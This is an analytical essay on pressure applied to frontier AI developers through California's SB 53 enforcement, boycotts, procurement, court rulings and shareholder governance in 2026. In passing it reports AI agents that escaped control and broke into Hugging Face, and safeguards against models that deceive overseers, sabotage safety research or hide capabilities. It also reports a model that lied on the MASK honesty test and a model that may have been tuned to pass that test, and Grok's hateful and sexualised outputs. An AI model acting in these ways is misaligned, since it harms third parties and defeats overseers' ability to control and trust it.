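SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in California at the start of 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier-model developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. They must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. They also must not make misleading statements about their compliance.

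It is still "totally up to [the company] to choose what the rules are," Johnston told Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why, but it can't lawfully leave a rule in place and ignore it. A federal deception case over a broken promise would have to show that the company misled people, but under SB 53 departing from the framework is itself a violation.

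The law also gives watchdogs more to read. The law firm O'Melveny notes that when a large developer publishes a report on a new model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also regularly assess the risks from using its models internally, but it sends those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so watchdogs may never see them. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

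Only the attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. A watchdog that finds a breach can publish it and send it to his office, but it can't force him to act.

The reporting rules also had a large gap. None of them covered the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed anyway, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models that are still in training or evaluation. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this would raise costs for smaller competitors, but accepted that the protections might be necessary.

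### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating also required safeguards against a model that deceives its overseers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place, so the group accused it of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53.

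OpenAI answered that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

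OpenAI needs to win two separate disputes, one of which is about what the framework says. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Gallagher reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. She adds that, according to page 29 of the safety report itself, the safeguards might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

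The other dispute is over the model's capacity for long-range autonomy. OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure this, so it used substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. That makes it hard to be confident that the new model was below OpenAI's threshold, though it doesn't prove that the model had crossed it, since OpenAI hadn't said exactly where the threshold was.

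Even by OpenAI's account, the company clarified a legally binding rule in a document it released with the model the rule applied to. It could have amended the framework first. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

### The missing risk tiers

The second allegation needs less interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations. According to Forlini, it provides for OpenAI to assess each new model in four categories and to give it a risk tier from one to three in each:

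- cyber offence;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

Each tier commits OpenAI to particular safeguards. On 14 September The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published a tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September. It counted at least three violations.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as explaining how its practices correspond to specific legal requirements. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced on the day of Astra's release that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

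This reply works reasonably well for the cyber category, where a "Critical" rating is probably more informative to the public than a tier would be. It doesn't address loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess, according to The Midas Project. That omission is hard to defend in a year when OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. Outsiders can't tell, because they can see only that the tiers are missing from the system cards. If OpenAI did assign them, the outcome could depend on whether its framework and the law required it to publish the tiers themselves or only a summary of the risks.

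| | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Document at issue | Preparedness Framework | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
| Alleged failure | No safeguards against misaligned behaviour | No published risk tiers |
| OpenAI's reply | The rule also requires long-range autonomy | Its main framework already covers serious risks |
| What would settle it | A ruling on the wording, and a better test of autonomy | OpenAI's internal assessments, and a ruling on what it had to publish |

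The fines would be tiny for OpenAI. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each missing tier, the maximum for the twelve violations would be $12 million, or about 0.002 percent of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher cites. An official finding that OpenAI broke a safety law could hurt it far more, since customers, investors and legislators would hear about it.

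### What the state has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, hasn't announced a penalty over either allegation. In February his office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Hirst and Hossain write in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws.

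The state's public action has concerned the break-ins. In September Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and served OpenAI with a subpoena about its cybersecurity incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying it looked forward to providing information.

Bonta sued on 16 November, saying OpenAI hadn't done so. The California Attorney General's office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered the office's subpoenas with blog posts, a little other public information and a few dozen redacted communications. According to the complaint, OpenAI had admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it refused to give details of all the incidents.

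The title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53, but the state's argument resembles a watchdog's. It compares OpenAI's assurances about secure test environments and constant monitoring with what happened in July, and alleges that the company didn't comply with its own internal policies. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Those remedies could cost OpenAI far more than $12 million.

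OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has yet decided whether the state's allegations are true.

On this evidence, The Midas Project deserves little credit for the suit. The subpoena came two weeks after the group's September allegation, but hundreds of AI agents had attacked another company, which gave Bonta an obvious reason to act without prompting. The group's work may help if the state investigates more broadly whether OpenAI kept its promises, because the group has already dated and compared many of them.

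### Do watchdogs teach companies to promise less?

Punishing broken promises gives developers a reason to promise nothing or, where the law requires a framework, to write a vague one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a strict framework earns a developer $30 million in goodwill. Even if the developer tries to comply, there is a one in five chance that someone will catch it in a breach, which would cost it $100 million. A vague framework earns $5 million without that risk. The table gives the expected gain or loss from each framework, in millions of dollars.

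| | Strict framework | Vague framework |
|---|---|---|
| A breach costs $100 million | +10 | +5 |
| A breach costs $200 million | −10 | +5 |
| A breach costs $200 million, and raters penalise vagueness by $20 million | −10 | −15 |

Doubling the penalty makes the developer switch to the vague framework, but the developer switches back if raters also penalize vagueness. This is a reason to score companies on what they promise as well as on whether they keep their promises, as the AI Safety Index partly does.

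The best evidence for the objection is Anthropic's conduct. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher writes that the legal document is much less detailed and defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. For a time, therefore, the law bound Anthropic only to the vaguer of its two sets of promises. Gallagher works for a group that wants stricter rules, but the account is plausible because a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise keeping its binding promises vague.

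Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause, in February 2026, is weaker evidence. One reason for the change was competition. Another was what Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, described as enormous pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Neither reason involves watchdogs, and The Midas Project had given Anthropic its best grade a year earlier.

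OpenAI's revisions don't clearly support the objection that watchdogs can cause companies to promise less. Three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, OpenAI published a document that added loss of control to the risks it would assess. The document's four risk categories match those in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so regulators probably deserve more credit for the addition than watchdogs do. In August OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself, but this followed the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's approach to the "Critical" threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). If OpenAI now removes the risk tiers instead of publishing them, that will be much better evidence for the objection.

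xAI shows what can happen to a very specific promise. Its August 2025 framework said it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 percent. The later model may really have been more honest, or xAI may have worked on it until it passed the test. Either way, the numerical limit let outsiders see the first breach immediately.

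Gallagher wants someone other than the companies to write the standards, and points to the independent board that does this for accounting under a federal regulator. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and Gallagher thinks he is probably right that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details. The EU code suggests a partial answer. It names the risks that every signatory must assess but leaves much of the testing method to the developer, so a company can still write a weak framework but can't leave out a named risk such as loss of control.

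## Customers as leverage: boycotts, business buyers and government procurement

Watchdogs can show that a developer broke a promise, but somebody else usually has to penalize the developer for it. Customers can do this by buying elsewhere, and some can also write conditions into a contract before they spend anything.

| Customer | Typical spending | How easily it can switch | Can it set conditions? |
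|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | Nothing, or about $20 a month | Within minutes | No |
| Business | Up to millions of dollars a year | With some effort, if its software depends on the model | Yes, if the contract is large enough |
| Government | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars per contract | Slowly | Yes, and it can impose them on its contractors too |

A single consumer who cancels costs the developer almost nothing, so a consumer campaign needs either a huge number of participants or a lot of press coverage. A boycott of ChatGPT in early 2026 seemed to have both.

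### QuitGPT's first demand

The QuitGPT campaign urges people to stop using ChatGPT. It took off in February 2026, soon after public records showed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, others joined because ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was screening résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

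That month QuitGPT also blamed OpenAI for users' psychotic episodes and emotional dependence on chatbots, and criticised its plans to show advertisements, the environmental impact of its data centres and its abandonment of its non-profit mission. But the group's only demand for ending its promotion of the boycott was that OpenAI's executives commit to ending all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the tech industry's super PAC (a fund that can spend unlimited money on elections).

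This demand was better than the long list of complaints might suggest, because OpenAI knew how to end the campaign and outsiders could check whether it had complied, since super PACs disclose their donors. Complying wouldn't have cost the company any revenue directly, although its executives might have lost favour with an administration that buys and can regulate its products. It also wouldn't have changed how OpenAI tests or releases its models.

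### The surge after the Pentagon agreement

On 27 February, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon collapsed because Anthropic wouldn't allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the military's classified networks. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* reported that QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting use for "any lawful purpose", including the two uses Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the contract included technical safeguards against abuse.

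The organisers then expanded their demand in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. They said OpenAI must also refuse to let its AI be used for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. They would end the boycott only when all the demands were "met and verified".

The new demand is closer to AI safety than the old one, but it's much harder to verify because outsiders can't see what happens on a classified network. The organisers had an obvious reason to respond to the Pentagon deal, but expanding the demand also gave executives less reason to concede, since any who had stopped their donations in February would have faced another demand in March.

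### What the counter counted

QuitGPT displayed a running total of people who had "taken action", which it defined in a footnote as sharing the campaign on social media or joining on its website. The total could therefore include people who had never paid for ChatGPT.

| When | Total claimed | What the total included, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 17,000 | People who said they had cancelled or would cancel |
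| Mid-February | 700,000 | Pledges to cancel |
| About 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, social media posts and sign-ups |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop using ChatGPT and social media posts |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social media shares and app data |

The first two figures come from TechRadar and Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* (2026), the next two from Farrant and FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), and the last from Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Dagens probably overstates what the 700,000 represents, since QuitGPT's footnote didn't limit the count to people who had pledged to cancel.

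Psst.org made the same mistake when its introduction to the interview said the campaign had mobilised over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. The organisers told Psst.org that 4.5 million people had joined, but estimated that the campaign had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, about 4 percent of that number. Psst.org hadn't verified either figure.

### What the app data show

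Sensor Tower, which estimates app usage, has data that don't depend on the campaigners. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. One-star reviews rose 775 percent. Claude climbed to first place in Apple's US app store, from 124th a month earlier, and on 2 March its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time.

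ChatGPT's audience barely shrank, though. Its daily users in the United States fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday, but were only 2 percent below the previous week, so the drop was probably mostly the usual weekend dip. Its daily users worldwide rose 3 percent on Monday, and its mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

These numbers are compatible because so few people delete an app on an ordinary day that uninstalls can quadruple with little effect on the total. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription. The organisers told Psst.org that uninstalls had increased by almost 600 percent, about twice the first-day rise Lee reported.

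ChatGPT was also losing market share before the boycott. Alberto (2026) notes in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* that its share of the US mobile market for AI chatbots fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, while Gemini and Grok gained. Crediting the boycott with all of ChatGPT's losses since February would overstate its effect, because ChatGPT was already losing customers to better or cheaper competitors.

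### An upper bound on the lost revenue

QuitGPT's counter stood at 2.5 million people in early March. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $50 million a month, or $600 million a year. That would have been at most 3 percent of its annualized revenue, which had passed $20 billion in late 2025.

| Cancelled subscriptions | Lost revenue per year | Share of $20 billion |
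|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (everyone counted in early March) | $600 million | 3% |
| 4.5 million (everyone the organisers later claimed) | $1.08 billion | 5.4% |
| 200,000 (the organisers' own estimate) | $48 million | 0.24% |

The second row exaggerates the loss further, because OpenAI was growing. The same amount would be 3.6 percent of its target of about $30 billion for 2026.

The bound isn't quite strict, because some subscribers pay for more expensive plans and others may have quit without telling QuitGPT. But those omissions are almost certainly smaller than the overcount, since by Alberto's figures only about one ChatGPT user in eighteen pays. A free user who leaves may save OpenAI money, although that will change if advertisements make free users profitable.

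The organisers also claimed to have reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so there was no share price to check this against. The claimed fall would be 0.2 percent of the company's $730 billion valuation, about what one would expect if its value fell in proportion to its revenue.

To estimate how many people it would take to kill ChatGPT, Alberto cites an experiment in which a committed minority of 25 percent could overturn a group's habits. That would be 225 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. He admits that an experiment on groups of 20 people may not apply to a product that is easy to leave. The threshold is also too high because a boycott can win without killing the company, as long as it costs the company more than the concession would. Ending a few political donations might cost quite little.

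### Did OpenAI change its terms?

In response to the backlash, OpenAI's Altman wrote on X, "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," and announced plans to amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision".

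This was a partial concession on surveillance. Altman's announcement didn't include a ban on autonomous weapons, and the organisers were still demanding an end to the donations when they spoke to Psst.org. The public also can't verify compliance, because it can't check how the Pentagon uses the models.

The change came within days of the deal and the surge in uninstalls, so angry customers probably contributed to it. It's much harder to tell how much QuitGPT contributed, because Anthropic had just publicly refused the same customer, and anyone following the news could compare the two companies without a campaign. QuitGPT's organisers credit pressure from OpenAI's employees as well as from the public.

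The QuitGPT boycott was mostly about politics and military use. The campaign didn't ask OpenAI to publish system cards on time, let outsiders test its models or stop training at some level of capability. It recommended Gemini and Claude as alternatives, so people who followed its advice might move to another frontier developer.

In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of AI companies, called for a boycott on safety grounds in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026). He argued that developers were knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent, and had no serious plan for the risks. A boycott of the whole technology wouldn't just send customers to another developer, but it asks users to give up the tool entirely, and no single company can end it by agreeing to demands. Rutger Bregman, a historian who promoted QuitGPT, thinks successful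 boycotts are narrow and easy, unlike the one Marcus proposes.

### Business buyers

One of QuitGPT's smaller efforts may have had more leverage than its main campaign. A supporter at the University of Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract that the organisers say is worth over $1 million a year, as much revenue as about 4,200 individual subscriptions. The signatories also had some standing with the university, as students did when they pressed their universities to drop Russell Athletic.

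A large business customer can write safety requirements into its contract as well as threaten to leave. For example, a hospital group about to sign a $3 million-a-year contract with an AI developer could first send the developer a safety questionnaire, then add a clause requiring it to follow its own published safety framework. If the developer broke the framework, the hospital group could end the contract early without penalty. The clause would turn a voluntary commitment into a contractual duty that the hospital group could enforce without waiting for an attorney general.

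Businesses do switch developers. Alberto reports that OpenAI's share of what companies spend on language models fell from 50 percent in 2023 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent. But this is weak evidence that companies use their spending to influence safety. Anthropic's lead was larger in coding, where it had 54 percent of the market to OpenAI's 21 percent, so many of these customers may just have wanted better code. Contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a buyer asked for anything on safety, let alone whether the developer changed its conduct as a result.

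Buyers also care about some kinds of safety more than others. A bank has good reason to ask whether an AI agent could leak its data, but much less reason to ask whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the harm from a weapon would fall mostly on people who aren't party to the contract. Insurers could require safeguards before covering a company that uses AI, but a catastrophe might be too large for them to cover, as Anthropic has warned its investors.

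Defence contractors have started to receive requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The requests result from the Pentagon's ban on the company, which began when Anthropic refused to remove safeguards. This is evidence that certification can spread through a supply chain, but in this case it has penalised a developer for being too restrictive.

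### The letters against Grok

Governments can set safety conditions on everything they buy, and campaigners have asked the US government to enforce its existing ones. On 28 August 2025 more than 30 groups, led by the consumer organisation Public Citizen, wrote to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies. They asked it to bar Grok, xAI's chatbot, from all federal work.

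Axios (2025) noted that most of the groups objected to many of Trump's policies but based their case on his own order against "woke AI". The order requires agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral models. OMB's rules also tell agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its risks. The groups argued in Public Citizen's *Coalition Urges OMB to Block Federal Adoption of xAI’s Grok* that Grok met neither the order's requirements nor OMB's. It had called itself "MechaHitler", repeated Holocaust denial and accused South Africans of "white genocide", and xAI had published no safety testing.

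In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, instead agreed to offer Grok to all of them for 42 cents each. More than 20 groups then signed a second letter, described in Public Citizen's *Follow Up Letter Calls on OMB to Block Grok Implementation*.

The coalition wrote to OMB a third time in early 2026, after Grok produced sexualised images of women and apparent minors. Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok* asked OMB to suspend Grok, investigate how it was approved, and require disclosure of all its safety tests before considering further use. The last request would use federal purchasing as leverage over safety testing. Few of QuitGPT's supporters could have gained such leverage by cancelling a subscription.

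These letters targeted OMB, though the groups hoped to change what happened to xAI. They had a specific demand and strong arguments but very little to threaten OMB with, so the effort was closer to lobbying than to a pressure campaign. Grok was also priced so low that losing the deal would cost xAI almost nothing at first. If 400 agencies had signed up, xAI would have collected $168. The deal's main value to xAI was the larger contracts that might follow.

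OMB didn't order agencies to drop Grok, but few seem to have wanted it. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* found more than 400 AI uses with a named vendor in the 2025 federal records. Only three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Claude. The records usually leave out national security work, so they may understate Grok's use.

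The letters are unlikely to explain most of this. The records cover 2025, so the third letter came too late to affect them, and some agencies may have preferred other products. The government's own testers had also found problems. The News International's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, describes a GSA report that found that Grok-4 was not safe enough for general agency use. The GSA kept Grok off its own experimental platform for federal employees. The New Republic's *Trump Team Finally Realizes Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Is a Disaster* adds that a warning from the agency's Ed Forst reached the White House, whose chief of staff then called a senior xAI executive.

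Officials can test a model before using it, which gives them an advantage over consumers, but they don't always finish the tests first. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began a Grok pilot in June 2025, and the Energy Department's inventory still listed its pre-deployment testing as in progress the following winter, according to FedScoop's *An Energy Department-run national lab is piloting xAI’s Grok*.

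xAI did reduce the number of abusive images, but procurement probably had little to do with it. By then several attorneys general were demanding action, and the European Commission had opened an investigation. D.C. Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit* describes the company's measures as limited and asks for assurances that they will last.

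### The Pentagon against Anthropic

While civilian officials worried about Grok's safety, the Pentagon was preparing to use it in classified work. The Pentagon was also removing Claude, although a 2024 National Security Agency review had found vulnerabilities in Grok that Claude didn't have.

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. According to its court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon started using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

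The Pentagon then ran something close to its own pressure campaign. On 27 February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon had 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and contractors could no longer use it in their work for the department.

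The ban on contractors using Claude could do Anthropic far more damage than the loss of one contract. Suppose a contractor earns $500 million a year from the Pentagon and spends $2 million on Claude. If it isn't sure whether its accounting department may use Claude, it will probably cancel the whole subscription rather than risk the $500 million. National Law Review says the rules leave this kind of question open and that some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely.

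Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| | Federal court in Northern California | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk under the law? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the company have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon punish Anthropic for its speech? | Yes | No |
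| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The central issue in the Washington case was the meaning of "manipulate". The law covers the risk that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but they said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

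Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, since it follows words such as "sabotage", and warned that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked. National Law Review similarly says that a supplier of ordinary software might also count as a risk if it can send updates or cut off a customer that hasn't paid.

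The ruling allows the ban on Defense Department work but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. So far the ban seems to have done the company little harm. Even if the Pentagon had paid the entire $200 million contract in one year, it would have been 1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $20 billion in March. Some consumers rewarded the company's refusal, and the appeals court noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. Much of that growth probably had other causes, such as demand for its coding tools.

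A smaller developer might not be able to refuse. If a company with $500 million in revenue got $200 million of it from the Pentagon and its contractors, the same ban could cost it 40 percent of its sales. Procurement can therefore discourage restraint most at the companies that depend most on government business, though what happened to Anthropic may also discourage it at larger ones.

This also makes QuitGPT's second demand more expensive for OpenAI to meet, because OpenAI would have to keep the two restrictions that led the Pentagon to ban Anthropic. By the organisers' own estimate, the boycott had cost OpenAI about $48 million a year in subscriptions. Losing a contract the size of Anthropic's would cost more than four times that, not counting any contractors that also left.

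The law may still change. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Trump administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). If Henderson's reading prevails, a developer could openly restrict its models without risking this label, but the Pentagon could still buy from a competitor that accepts its terms.

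## Investors and employees as leverage

Shareholders and staff have closer ties to a developer than its customers do. Shareholders own part of the company and can put questions to a vote, while staff build the models and can leave for a competitor.

### How a shareholder proposal works

In the United States, a shareholder who has owned enough stock for long enough can write a proposal of up to 500 words, and the company generally has to send it to investors before its annual meeting. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set the current thresholds in 2020: $25,000 of stock held for one year, $15,000 held for two years, or $2,000 held for three. Shareholders can resubmit a failed proposal only if it got at least 5 percent of the vote the first time, 15 percent the second time and 25 percent after that.

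Most shareholder proposals are advisory because state law puts the board in charge of running the company. A company can usually omit from its proxy statement a proposal that orders the board to act, so sponsors word their proposals as requests. The board can legally ignore even a majority vote, though directors who do so may lose support at the next election.

Sponsors often withdraw a shareholder proposal if the company agrees to part of it. Most proposals that reach a vote are therefore ones on which talks failed, so counting only votes leaves out some of the successes of shareholder proposals.

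Companies recently got more freedom to exclude shareholder proposals. In November 2025, the SEC's staff stopped ruling on most disputes over exclusion for the season that ran to September 2026. Sponsors could still sue, but a lawsuit costs far more than the $2,000 of stock that can qualify a shareholder to file a proposal.

### Votes on AI

The AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, asked Apple to report on its use of AI. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent company) about misinformation from generative AI. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked Microsoft how it obtained training data.

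| Meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI misinformation | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI and human rights | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on AI misinformation | About 18% |
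| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on how it obtains training data | About 36% |

All six failed, and so did a request about training data at Apple in February 2025. None asked a company to test its models for catastrophic risks or delay a release.

It's hard to credit the votes with any change. Microsoft published its first yearly report on responsible AI five months after the 2023 vote, but it had promised the White House such a report before the vote. Apple joined the White House commitments five months after its vote, but fifteen other companies had already joined without such a vote.

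The low figures at Meta and Alphabet are partly due to their founders' super-voting shares, which carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta with roughly 13 percent of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half the votes at Alphabet. If a founder votes no, the support among everyone else is

support among other shareholders = total support ÷ (1 − founders' share of the vote)

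For Meta this gives 17 ÷ 0.39, or about 44 percent. For Alphabet it gives about 37 percent, nearly the same as Apple's result, although Alphabet's published figure was less than half of Apple's. Both estimates assume that everyone voted, so the true figures were probably higher. At either company, a proposal can still fail even if every outside shareholder votes for it.

### Anthropic lists and OpenAI waits

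Nobody can file a shareholder proposal like this at a private company. Its owners are mostly founders, staff and investors who bought in on negotiated terms, so campaigners have to persuade those investors or approach the shareholders of listed companies that own a stake in it.

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to the SEC on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). It published them on 26 October, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion.

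OpenAI is still private. It filed for an IPO in June and had planned to list in 2026, but is now working towards the first half of 2027, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). In September Altman said it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thought the safety fears were valid but wondered whether a future apocalypse was easier to talk about than present concerns.

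OpenAI's investors may have more leverage while it stays private, because it is spending billions of dollars a month and needs to keep raising money. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had not closed the deal. But Exame attributes investors' doubts to OpenAI's losses and doesn't report that they asked for safer models.

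### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's listing let the public buy shares but gave them no control. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* describes five classes of stock.

| Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|
| Seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% on most matters |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors |
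| Public and other ordinary shareholders (Class A) | The remaining 49.9% |
| Other employees (Class E) | A few narrow issues |
| Strategic partners (Class N) | None, unless the law requires it |

The founders' majority extends to shareholder proposals generally, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A safety proposal would lose by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every other shareholder voted for it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A campaigner therefore presumably needs to persuade four founders rather than millions of investors.

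Amazon and Google each held a stake worth over $100 billion at the offering price. But strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, so persuading Amazon's shareholders to press Anthropic might not win many votes.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company. They can replace a majority of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly. A lower share price wouldn't cost the trustees anything, so campaigners would have to convince them that Anthropic was neglecting its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

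### What a listing adds

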